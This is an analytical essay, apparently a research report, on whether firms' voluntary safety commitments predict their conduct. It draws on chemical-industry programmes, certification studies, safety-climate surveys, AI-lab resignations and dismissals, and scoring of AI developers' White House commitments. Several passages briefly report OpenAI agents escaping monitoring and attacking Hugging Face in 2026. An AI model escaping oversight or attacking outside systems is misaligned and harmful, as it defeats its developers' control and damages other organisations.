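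Firms that emitted more than expected were more likely to be members, and so were firms in dirtier branches of the industry. An outsider should therefore have taken membership as a mildly bad sign. Part of the difference may arise because firms that count their emissions carefully and report them honestly look dirtier than firms that don't. Many of the 130 firms that took part in 1990 had joined the association before the programme existed, so they had not joined to make a claim about safety.

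Members' scores then improved by 0.045 standard deviations a year less than those of non-members, a small but statistically significant difference. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself, the difference was no longer significant. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Neither test gave any sign that the programme had helped its members.

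Responsible Care may have helped non-members improve. Across the industry, toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. After the programme began, annual progress sped up by about 11 percentage points at the average non-member, but by only about 2 points at the average member. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the firms outside it. If so, it caused improvement but did not make membership a better guide to which firms were improving. Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

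Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more thoroughly with the question of who joined. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. One of their instruments was conditions at a company's other plants. For instance, if a chemical company faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs it less because it already has to do some of the work. If the company joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to conditions in Louisiana. Another instrument was whether a firm had belonged to the trade association before the programme began.

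They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset between three and four years of that decline. This is what Brunsson would predict if the programme's good name relieved pressure on members to do more. But the estimate would be wrong if companies responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving dirty production to Louisiana, or if cleaner technology spread from one plant to another.

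In an earlier draft under the same title, with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no significant effect on pollution per employee. In a plain regression, membership was associated with roughly 20% more pollution, but with instrumental variables the estimate fell to between 3% and 5%, with a likely range from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase. Most of the raw difference therefore came from the kind of firm that joined. Because the estimated increase depends so much on the sample and method, it is safer to conclude that the unaudited programme did not reduce pollution than that it increased it.

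### Responsible Care and accidents

The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013). They studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, or 69%. If that is right, an unaudited promise with no penalties made chemical plants much safer, as holders of the constitutive view would hope.

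In the raw figures, however, members had more accidents than other plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* gives annual rates of 1.59 accidents per 100 plants for members and 1.12 for others, counting accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. The benefit of membership appears only after correcting for which firms joined. For this correction, the researchers used as an instrument the share of a firm's toxic emissions that the law already required it to cut. Firms with a high share could join at little extra cost, and the researchers argue that the law had no direct effect on accidents, because cleaning up chimney emissions doesn't reduce the risk of a reactor exploding.

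With this correction, they estimate that members had 1.32 accidents per 100 plants with the programme and would have had 4.31 without it. That is hard to believe, because it implies that without the programme members would have been nearly four times as accident-prone as non-members. Their estimate for accidents involving chemical processes or violations related to the programme's codes is even harder to believe. These accidents are a subset of the total, yet their estimated rate without the programme is 6.70, compared with 4.31 for all accidents. The two estimates come from separate regressions on only 304 accidents, and both results were significant only at the 10% level. When the researchers instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated reduction fell to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

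Some reduction is still plausible. Chief executives had to sign their companies' reports and face their peers at regional meetings, and plants had to audit their own safety. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that this drew managers' attention to hazards they already had reason to fix. Preventing an explosion saves a company money on insurance and lawsuits, and its workers have an interest in helping. But cutting toxic emissions often requires expensive new equipment, and companies gained little by buying it because the law didn't limit several of the chemicals. If this explanation is right, the firms kept their promise only where doing so was in their interest.

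The association made outside audits compulsory from 2005. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues compared accidents at member and non-member plants before and after the change and found no significant effect. They also did not find the earlier benefit of membership in data from 1995 to 2010. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its first years, or that other firms had caught up.

Their published paper, *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, covered 1,136 facilities and reached the same conclusion about audits. But its 10,315 yearly observations would contain only about 130 accidents at the rate in the earlier study. With so few accidents, the researchers had little chance of detecting a useful effect, even if audits had one.

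Li and colleagues' draft also cites a 2013 working paper that reported larger cuts in pollution among members once audits began. If audits helped reduce pollution but not accidents, they made a difference where firms had the least reason to act on their own. But an early draft is weak support for that conclusion. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), the revised and published version of the working paper, uses a sample of 821 plants.

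### Certificates for safety and environmental management

Two widely used certificates involved outside audits from the start. OHSAS 18001, since replaced by ISO 45001, was a standard for managing health and safety at work, and ISO 14001 is a standard for environmental management. Auditors check that an organisation has the required procedures, such as identifying hazards, setting targets and reviewing progress, but they don't require a particular injury rate or emissions level. A certified factory could therefore have an excellent system on paper while its shop floor remained dangerous, which would be means-ends decoupling.

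In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) examined whether certified workplaces are safer. According to a working paper from the same project, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance?*, they linked records from some of the world's largest certification companies to injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. This was better than asking certified firms about their own success, although the government's injury figures also come from employers.

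BSI's *Do Management Systems Really Improve Health and Safety Performance?* cites this research and reports a 20% improvement among firms that adopted the standard. BSI sells certification, so its summary deserves some caution. Even if the figure is right, some or all of the improvement could be a selection effect.

Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied changes over time at 211 certified manufacturers listed on American stock markets. Safety improved more than they would have expected without certification, and so did sales growth, productivity and profitability. The gains were larger in firms whose operations were complex and tightly coupled, the conditions in which Perrow expected precautions to be least adequate. But the researchers measured ordinary performance, not disasters. The breadth of the gains is also a little suspicious,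 because a firm with capable new managers might get certified, reduce injuries and sell more at the same time. Smaller studies in other countries have found mixed results across companies and industries.

The main American studies of ISO 14001 are favourable. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash examined more than 3,000 facilities that counted as major sources of air pollution under federal law, and found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others. They called the standard a "weak sword" because its monitoring and penalties are limited, and took the result as evidence that even modest enforcement can discourage firms from shirking. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, they studied about 3,700 facilities and found that certification also improved compliance with government regulations.

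Other researchers have been more doubtful. *Which types of environmental management systems are related to greater environmental improvements* (2020) lists several studies on each side and treats the question as open. One reason for the disagreement may be timing. Li and colleagues cite work by Michael Toffel which found that ISO 14001 improved environmental performance more for early adopters than for later ones. Westphal and Zajac found the same pattern in executive pay plans. Another reason may be that factories with identical certificates can put very different amounts of work into their management systems.

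### A pledge without checks

In August 2019 the chief executives of many of America's largest companies signed a statement by their lobbying group, the Business Roundtable, declaring that a corporation exists to deliver value to all its stakeholders, including workers and communities, not only shareholders. The statement had no targets, audits or penalties. It wasn't specifically about safety, but it closely resembles the values that AI developers publish, and researchers could compare companies that signed it with those that didn't.

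*Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2024) found no evidence that companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 pledge to serve all stakeholders had treated stakeholders better before signing or began to do so afterwards. Compared with their peers, signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often, emitted more carbon and relied more on government subsidies. By these measures, signing did not indicate better conduct and may have indicated worse. Closer regulatory scrutiny of prominent companies might explain the additional recorded violations, but not the higher emissions.

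*CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about the same pledge. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia. Signatories also had better scores for their treatment of employees, communities and the environment, both when they signed in 2019 and later. That would make signing a useful predictor, mostly because companies with higher scores were more likely to sign.

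The two sets of researchers measured different things. Ratings of companies' social and environmental performance rely heavily on what the companies disclose, so a firm may score well because it describes its responsibilities well. Violations and emissions are more direct measures of conduct. Leaving Russia was also conduct, and sometimes expensive, but journalists and campaigners were watching every large company's decision, and they rarely watch compliance with labour law as closely. The evidence on Russia may show that signatories are more sensitive to public attention, which doesn't mean they are more responsible when nobody is looking.

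Neither study gives much support to the constitutive view. Its proponents could fairly say that a few years is too short for a company's words to change its conduct, and that nobody applied the steady pressure they think necessary. Rajgopal has made a similar complaint about the statement, asking why anyone should bother with such commitments if there is no way to hold people to them. Columbia Business School reports that he thinks customers are the best remaining hope, and that they can act only on what they can find out.

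### Why the results differ

| Claim and outcome | Outside audit | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, pollution to 2001 | No | No reduction, and possibly an increase |
| Responsible Care, accidents to 2001 | No | Fewer accidents, on uncertain estimates |
| Responsible Care, accidents after 2005 | Yes | No detectable effect of audits |
| OHSAS 18001, safety | Yes | Improvement at listed manufacturers |
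| ISO 14001, emissions | Yes | Larger cuts in the main American studies, mixed results elsewhere |
| Business Roundtable, treatment of stakeholders | No | More violations and emissions, but better ratings |

Audited claims have tracked safer conduct better than unaudited ones. The audits may be the reason, as costly-signalling theory would predict, but audited claims also attract different firms. A factory has to pay for a certificate and prepare for the inspection, so managers who expect to fail may not apply. In contrast, chemical companies got Responsible Care together with their trade association's lobbying, and companies only had to sign the Roundtable's statement. Audits could therefore make a claim informative mainly by keeping careless firms away. Responsible Care is the only existing programme discussed here that later added audits, and the effect on accidents was too small to detect.

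Penalties probably help too, though few voluntary programmes have any serious ones. King and Lenox contrast the chemical industry with American nuclear power, where operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident. The institute inspected its members' plants and twice passed its assessment to the government regulator, which closed one plant. Joseph Rees, who studied the institute in depth, considered it highly successful. But nuclear operators also faced less competition than chemical firms. Almost all of them belonged to the institute, so nobody can compare members with similar non-members.

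According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King has since suggested that effective programmes generally combine pressure from campaigners or regulators with an impartial way of judging compliance. The systematic review *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* found that enforcing government rules reduces workplace accidents fairly consistently, but not by much. This suggests that penalties would not quickly make weak safety promises reliable.

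Promises seem to need specific wording if anyone is to check them, but specific wording doesn't seem to be enough to make companies keep them. Responsible Care required companies to reduce waste but didn't say by how much, so the requirement was almost impossible to break. By contrast, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme, launched in 1991, asked companies to help cut releases of 17 chemicals by a third and then by half, by fixed dates. Li and colleagues cite some studies that found the programme reduced pollution and others that found it did not. A company can meet a target measured in pounds by cutting the releases that are cheapest to cut, whether or not they are the most dangerous. One of the negative studies weighted the chemicals by their danger to health and found no reduction in several key industries.

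How much a firm gains by keeping its word may matter as much as any of these factors. In the chemical industry, accidents hurt the companies that had them, while much of the harm from legal pollution fell on other people. If AI developers are similar, outsiders should trust their promises to protect model weights, their main asset, from theft more than their promises to prevent harms that would fall on others.

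### Extending the findings to rare disasters

Researchers could test Responsible Care's effect on pollution because every plant polluted every year, but disasters on the scale of Bhopal are too rare to study in the same way. King and Lenox left accidents out of their study because they are so infrequent that a firm's accident record is little guide to how well it is run. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had 23,780 yearly observations of chemical plants but found no significant effect on fatal accidents, of which there were only about a hundred.

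AI developers provide far less data. Suppose ten companies operate for ten years. Five are careful and each have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, while the other five each have a 1% chance. There is a 47% chance that neither group causes a catastrophe in the decade, in which case their records would look the same to outsiders. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 4,700 company-years of data from each group, which would take five companies more than 900 years to produce.

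Counts of smaller harms can be a poor guide to the risk of a disaster, because the two can have different causes. After an explosion killed and injured workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board found that the refinery's low rate of personal injuries had given a misleading picture of its safety. Handrails and hard hats prevent the common injuries, but the explosion had more to do with pressure, instruments and maintenance. The board, quoted by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, said that cost-cutting and production pressure from senior executives had weakened the refinery's protection against such accidents. An AI developer might similarly become very good at stopping its chatbot from insulting customers without getting any better at keeping control of its agents.

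The findings about incentives and selection should carry over to AI better than the estimated percentages. There is no reason to expect unchecked promises about rare disasters to be more reliable than those about toxic emissions were. If anything, they may be less reliable, because a company can measure its pollution every year but may go decades without learning that its precautions against catastrophe are inadequate. The benefits of certification are less clearly transferable. An auditor can check whether a factory has had fewer injuries since it adopted a procedure, and correct the procedure if it hasn't. Nobody can yet test precautions against an AI catastrophe this way.

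Outsiders can still examine conduct directly, without waiting for its consequences. The Public Interest Research Group, for example, found that most chemical facilities would not share the information they had promised to make available. Researchers could likewise check whether an AI developer ran the tests it had promised and whether it released a model before finishing them. But they would have no equivalent of the Toxics Release Inventory, to which companies were legally required to report whether or not they belonged to Responsible Care. King and Lenox remarked that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

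## Whether employees' accounts predict conduct better than official ones

Outsiders have no public record of AI developers' conduct comparable to a pollution inventory, but employees can often see whether a team finished its tests or what happened to an engineer who asked for a delay. An organisation's leaders publish one description of its practice, while its staff give others to survey researchers, journalists and each other. If staff know more than the published version contains and have less reason to flatter the company, their descriptions should predict its conduct better.

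### Advertised values and employees' opinions

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), in *The value of corporate culture*, compared the values companies listed on their websites with their employees' opinions of managers, to see which went with better financial performance. The opinions came from Great Place to Work Institute surveys at more than 1,000 American firms, according to Chicago Booth Review (2014). The surveys asked, for example, whether management's actions matched its words.

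The advertised values appeared irrelevant to performance, but firms performed better where employees considered top managers trustworthy and ethical. An earlier draft, *The Value of Corporate Values* (2011), reported that advertised values were also uncorrelated with the values that employees, and even managers, held.

This may be partly because nearly all companies advertise the same values. According to a 2014 research summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 85% of the large American companies in the S&P 500 had a web page about their principles and values. The most common value was innovation, which 80% mentioned. Employees' opinions of their managers vary much more, so they can help distinguish companies whose websites list similar values.

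The study doesn't establish that honest managers make a company successful. Klein (2013), in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture*, noted that the data came from a single point in time, so success could have made employees think better of their managers. The researchers tried to correct for this halo effect. A profitable company could also be honest with its staff but careless towards its neighbours, so the result is only indirect evidence about safety.

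Donald Sull and his colleagues made a similar comparison in *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2020. They used a machine-learning algorithm to sort more than a million reviews from Glassdoor, where employees rate their employers anonymously, by the values they mentioned. The main result, as quoted by the consultancy NOBL Academy, is that across 562 companies, how strongly a company emphasised a value had almost nothing to do with how well employees thought it lived up to that value. All nine correlations were very weak, and four were negative.

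Sull's team compared companies' stated values with employees' reviews, and people who write reviews may be unusually pleased or angry. The study is good evidence that job applicants can't learn from a values page what a company is like to work for. To find out whether employees' opinions predict conduct, researchers need a separate record of what the organisation did.

### How researchers measure safety climate

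Factories and building sites keep such a record because they count injuries. *Safety climate* is employees' shared perception of how much safety matters in their workplace, which researchers measure by survey. The Israeli psychologist Dov Zohar developed the method in a 1980 study of 20 factories. Workers typically rate on a five-point scale how much they agree that, for example, managers act quickly when someone reports a hazard, or their supervisor insists on the safety rules even when work is behind schedule. Good questions cover what managers do when safety conflicts with something else, which a statement of values usually leaves out.

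A team's average score describes a shared perception only if its members roughly agree. If half of them answer 1 and half answer 5, the average is the same as if everyone had answered 3, but there is no shared perception. One common check compares the variance of the answers with the variance expected if everyone answered at random, which is 2 on a five-point scale. If a team's answers have a variance of 0.5, its agreement is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. Many researchers accept anything above about 0.7.

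*Workplace safety* (Christian, Bradley and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies. Safety climate had a correlation of about 0.5 with safe behaviour, such as following procedures and wearing protective equipment. Its correlation with accidents and injuries was −0.39 when researchers used a group's shared climate, but only −0.14 when they used individual workers' perceptions. *Safety at work* (Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann, 2011) drew on 203 samples with more than 186,000 people. It counted safety climate, leadership and help from colleagues as parts of a supportive environment, which, of the job resources it examined, most consistently explained differences in safety across industries.

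A correlation of −0.39 means that climate accounts for about 15% of the variation in injuries. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve and two workplaces are chosen at random, the one with the better climate will have fewer injuries about as often as the table shows.

| Comparison | Correlation | Bets won out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No relationship | 0 | 50 |
| One worker's perception and accidents | −0.14 | 54 |
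| Organisation's climate and later injuries | −0.24 | 58 |
| Group's climate and injuries | −0.39 | 63 |
| Climate and safe behaviour | 0.5 | 67 |

An inspector who could visit only 100 of 1,000 factories could usefully start with those where workers rate the safety climate lowest. A customer who used the same ratings to pick the safer of two suppliers would still be wrong more than a third of the time. Predictions from real surveys would be slightly less accurate than those in the table, because the researchers adjusted their correlations upwards to correct for measurement error.

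The figure for later injuries comes from Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety climate and injuries*. They separated studies that measured climate before the injuries from those that measured it afterwards. An organisation's climate had a correlation of about −0.29 with past injuries and about −0.24 with later ones. Workers who have seen colleagues get hurt naturally conclude that their employer is careless, so some of climate's apparent power to predict injuries is hindsight. Climate also predicted injuries less well over longer periods. Of the parts of safety climate, workers' belief that management was committed to safety predicted injuries best, which fits the finding about trustworthy managers.

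These studies suggest that employees' shared opinions have some predictive value, but they did not test whether those opinions predict better than the same companies' published safety statements. The case for preferring employees' accounts therefore rests on combining separate findings. Even if employees' opinions predict injuries on a building site, they may not predict harm caused by a software company, where staff rarely suffer the harm themselves and may not know that it has happened.

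### The author of OpenAI's safety reports

Nobody has published comparable data for AI developers, so outsiders depend on people who speak out. David Robinson is an unusual case because he had written much of OpenAI's official description of its own practice. In three and a half years at the company, he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. He resigned in October 2026 and explained why in *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*, an essay in The Atlantic.

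Robinson mainly criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge, which the company calls iterative deployment. He wrote that it was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. He wanted AI laboratories to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with slow planning and enough layers of protection that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. In passages that the newsletter thezvi quotes, he added that he had never, as far as he knew, met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also argued that nobody should build much more capable systems until new science can ensure that those systems make safe choices when people aren't watching.

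Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that the employee considered staying to fight for a change of approach, but decided that the company was moving too fast for this to be possible.

Some of Robinson's former colleagues agreed with him. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism correct and said that practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. Miles Brundage, who used to work there, regretted having helped to popularise iterative deployment, because it had given companies a licence to ship products with known flaws. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon disagreed, calling iterative deployment "a massive success". He argued that if the company now knew that further scaling was too dangerous, it had learned this by using that approach.

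OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that the company also pointed to its work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. This reply doesn't contradict Robinson, since a company can hold back a model and still employ nobody who knows how to run a reactor. If he is right, OpenAI could follow the framework he drafted and remain unsafe, which would be means-ends decoupling. His claim about expertise is the easiest to check, because OpenAI could name any safety engineers it has hired from other industries.

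But Robinson published his essay after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, so it can't count as a prediction of the attack. Like workers who fill in a survey after an explosion, he may have been partly describing what had already gone wrong.

### Warnings that came first

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, two years before the attack. On leaving, he wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get computing power, and he wanted the company to put more effort into areas including security and monitoring. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman replied that they didn't yet know when their models would reach the company's safety bar for release, and that it would be fine if this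 caused delays.

Both sides can point to events that support them. Security and monitoring failed in July 2026, which fits Leike's account, and two months later OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which fits the official reply. But Leike had named at least eight areas that needed more work, so a serious failure was likely to fall into one of them.

A New York Times report of September 2026, summarised in Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*, offers a more direct test. According to the report, OpenAI employees told executives they were worried about security protocols and the monitoring of models before some of the agents escaped. If so, at least some staff had a more accurate picture than the public, whom OpenAI was assuring of its constant oversight. But employees in any large company raise many concerns, and outsiders would need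 to know how many of the others were not followed by an incident.

Some employees' accounts are easier to check than others, as two resignations in February 2026 show. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to "truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. He gave no specific reason for leaving, so it is hard to say what would confirm or refute his account. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. The company had promised to label them and not to let them influence the answers. Tech Brew (2026) reports that she expected it to abandon these pledges because of the money at stake, a prediction that anyone can check in a few years.

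### The dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety and alignment employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. They gave their own account in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to the letter, he did his best to follow rules the company was still writing. Balesni had been discussing possible commitments with other companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, and had asked for that access to be removed when she no longer needed it. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

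OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that their investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter. They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They did not publish the evidence. The researchers complained of rumours about a memo to the board that nobody had raised with them. Outsiders can't tell from this exchange whether the dismissals were fair.

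One post gives a little evidence of how freely OpenAI's staff spoke before the dismissals. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that Wang warned after the dismissals that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next". If her former colleagues believe her, they will criticise the company less, even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals. A lack of criticism from staff would then be weak evidence that they were satisfied.

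### Staff concerns in November 2026

Current employees can also speak anonymously. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to stop training new ones. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, some of whom feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

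In this case the companies partly agreed with their staff. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might hold back even at a cost. Six days later Dario Amodei disclosed in an essay that Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule and delayed the first stage of training its next model for six weeks, according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan. The anonymous accounts were evidently not invented. But Anthropic's spokesperson had already mentioned a delay to training in Mills's article, so it isn't clear that the staff warned outsiders of it before the company did.

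Mills's sources are also a tiny and unknown fraction of the thousands of people who work at the two companies. They may have been right that many colleagues shared their fears, but nobody can tell from two dozen conversations whether "many" means 5% of the staff or 50%.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the United States government to support work on tools for deliberately slowing the automation of AI research. The signatories included senior figures such as OpenAI's chief scientist, so the statement doesn't neatly separate the views of staff from those of leaders. It also doesn't address whether any of their employers are careful.

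### Who speaks and who stays silent

People who leave in protest are not a random sample of employees. Someone who thinks the precautions are adequate has little reason to write about them, and most people who change jobs do so quietly. Some critics may also have grievances, new employers or books to promote, although others have given up a lot of money.

Confidentiality terms keep some critics silent. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep the shares they had already earned. Altman later said the provision for cancelling shares "should never have been" in the company's documents and that he hadn't known about it, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI gets defensive after losing top safety researchers*. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies to drop such agreements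 and let staff raise concerns anonymously. Most of them withheld their names, as Techopedia's *OpenAI Defends its Safeguards and Safety Record* reports. Employees who seemed content when they left under those terms may have stayed silent only to keep their shares.

Many current staff also own shares that could lose value after a long pause, which gives them a reason to think well of the company's precautions. They may have come to accept unsafe practices as normal (the "normalisation of deviance"), and they can't report problems that nobody at the company has noticed, as happened at first with the Hugging Face attack.

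Departures can raise the average rating that employees give an organisation's safety. *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, published by The Decoder, reports Altman saying that so many safety researchers left because his "vibes" didn't fit with traditional AI safety. Suppose 60 of a laboratory's 100 employees rate its safety climate at 4 out of 5 and the other 40 rate it at 2, giving an average of 3.2. If half of the critics resign and nobody replaces them, the average rises to 3.5, although the laboratory is no more careful and has lost 20 people who might have objected to a release.

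### A survey across AI developers

An anonymous safety-climate survey could correct several of these problems. An independent body would ask staff at every large developer the same questions, perhaps twice a year, and publish each company's results and response rate. It could ask whether managers would delay a launch if a team found a serious problem the week before, whether people who object suffer for it, and whether staff finish the required tests before the release date is set. No such survey appears to have been published. Outside experts grade AI companies on safety, but mostly from what the companies disclose.

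American hospitals offer a precedent, as they have used a standard questionnaire on patient safety since 2004. Many hospitals send their answers to a government agency, which publishes combined figures. AI developers would need to let their results be published company by company, because combined figures would not help anyone tell ten companies apart.

The survey would replace "many employees" with a percentage and include people who would never speak to a journalist. It could also show how opinion differs within a company. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes thezvi, thinks that Anthropic has a better safety culture than its rivals, particularly among technical staff, but that much of the company doesn't share it. That is one outsider's impression from conversations, which a survey could test.

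The main advantage of regular employee surveys is that the answers would be dated, so researchers could compare what employees said in March with what the company did in June instead of relying on accounts people gave after an accident. Such surveys would be useful at Anthropic now that it has sold shares to the public, because Guiso and his colleagues found that publicly traded firms are less able to sustain integrity.

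Establishing how well the scores predict conduct would take a long time. If ten developers took part and the true correlation were as strong as the 0.39 for workplace injuries, a single comparison between them would have about a one in five chance of reaching statistical significance. Changes within a company would be easier to detect. If 400 employees answered each survey on a five-point scale, and their answers typically differed from the average by 0.8, chance alone would rarely move that average by more than 0.11 between surveys. Regulators would have reason to ask questions if the average fell by more than that before a major release. A similar rise might mean only that critics had left, so the survey should also include people who resign.

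Companies would have reasons to interfere with the survey once its results affected their share price or dealings with regulators. Managers could hint at the answers they wanted, and employees with shares might give them. Anonymity would be hard to guarantee in a safety team of five, so the organisers would have to withhold results for small groups, which would include some of the people who know most. The dismissals at OpenAI make it more important that an outside body runs the survey, because employees who fear for their jobs are unlikely to trust a questionnaire from their employer.

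## Whether AI developers have kept their published commitments

Without staff surveys, outsiders have mostly judged AI developers by comparing their promises with what they later published. The comparison is easiest when a promise is precise and stays the same until the company has to act on it, but few AI safety promises meet both conditions. Researchers have had to decide for themselves what vague promises meant, and companies have rewritten several of the most important promises.

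### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

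Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording. They looked only at what the 16 companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not at leaks, news reports or outside analysis. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

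On average, companies met 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%) and Google (77%). Apple came last with 4 (13%), though it had signed the commitments less than six months before the cut-off. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested their models for every kind of risk named in the commitments, and no company got the point for helping citizens understand AI.

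Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives their average as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The figures differ because the paper lists Palantir among the companies that scored nothing but gives it full marks (three points) in the table of scores.

The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of their 480 judgements. Two people awarding points at random, at the average rate, would agree about half the time, so the agreement is only moderate. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' wording.

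One indicator for model weights was whether each company had "a robust insider threat detection program", as the companies had promised. Anthropic got the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy mentions an insider risk programme among its security measures. It got no point for another part of the same commitment, limiting access to the weights to people whose jobs require it, because the scorers found only general access controls in the policy. Yet in the policy's first version, Anthropic (2023) promised both in a single sentence that used almost the same words as the White House text. Neither score depended on whether Anthropic had ever caught an insider or refused an employee access.

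### What the scores can't show

The study therefore partly tests one self-description against another. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their practice. A company could have kept the other seven in private and scored nothing for them. This is especially likely for the commitment to protect model weights, because publishing details of the defences could help a thief. Developers have a strong commercial reason to protect their weights, so the low scores may reflect secrecy more than neglect.

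Some of the points were also easy to get. Fourteen companies received full marks on the four indicators for labelling AI-generated audio and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Without those indicators, Anthropic's score would fall from 80% to 77%. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US government. Companies also got credit for constructive steps even when their other conduct conflicted with them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-protection groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

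The study also cannot show what the companies would have done without making the promises. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices were already closer to the commitments, which would be a selection effect. They did not score any non-signatories. Applying the same indicators to xAI and Mistral, for instance, would have given some idea of whether signing predicts a company's behaviour.

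It is also unclear how many of the commitments had begun to apply. The July signatories limited them to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the others then available. Wang and colleagues scored each company's leading model at the end of 2024, so a company could lose points over a model that the original wording didn't cover.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies but more of their conduct. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, published this fourth edition in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence until 3 June on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They used company documents, news reports and independent research, and sent all nine companies a survey, which five returned.

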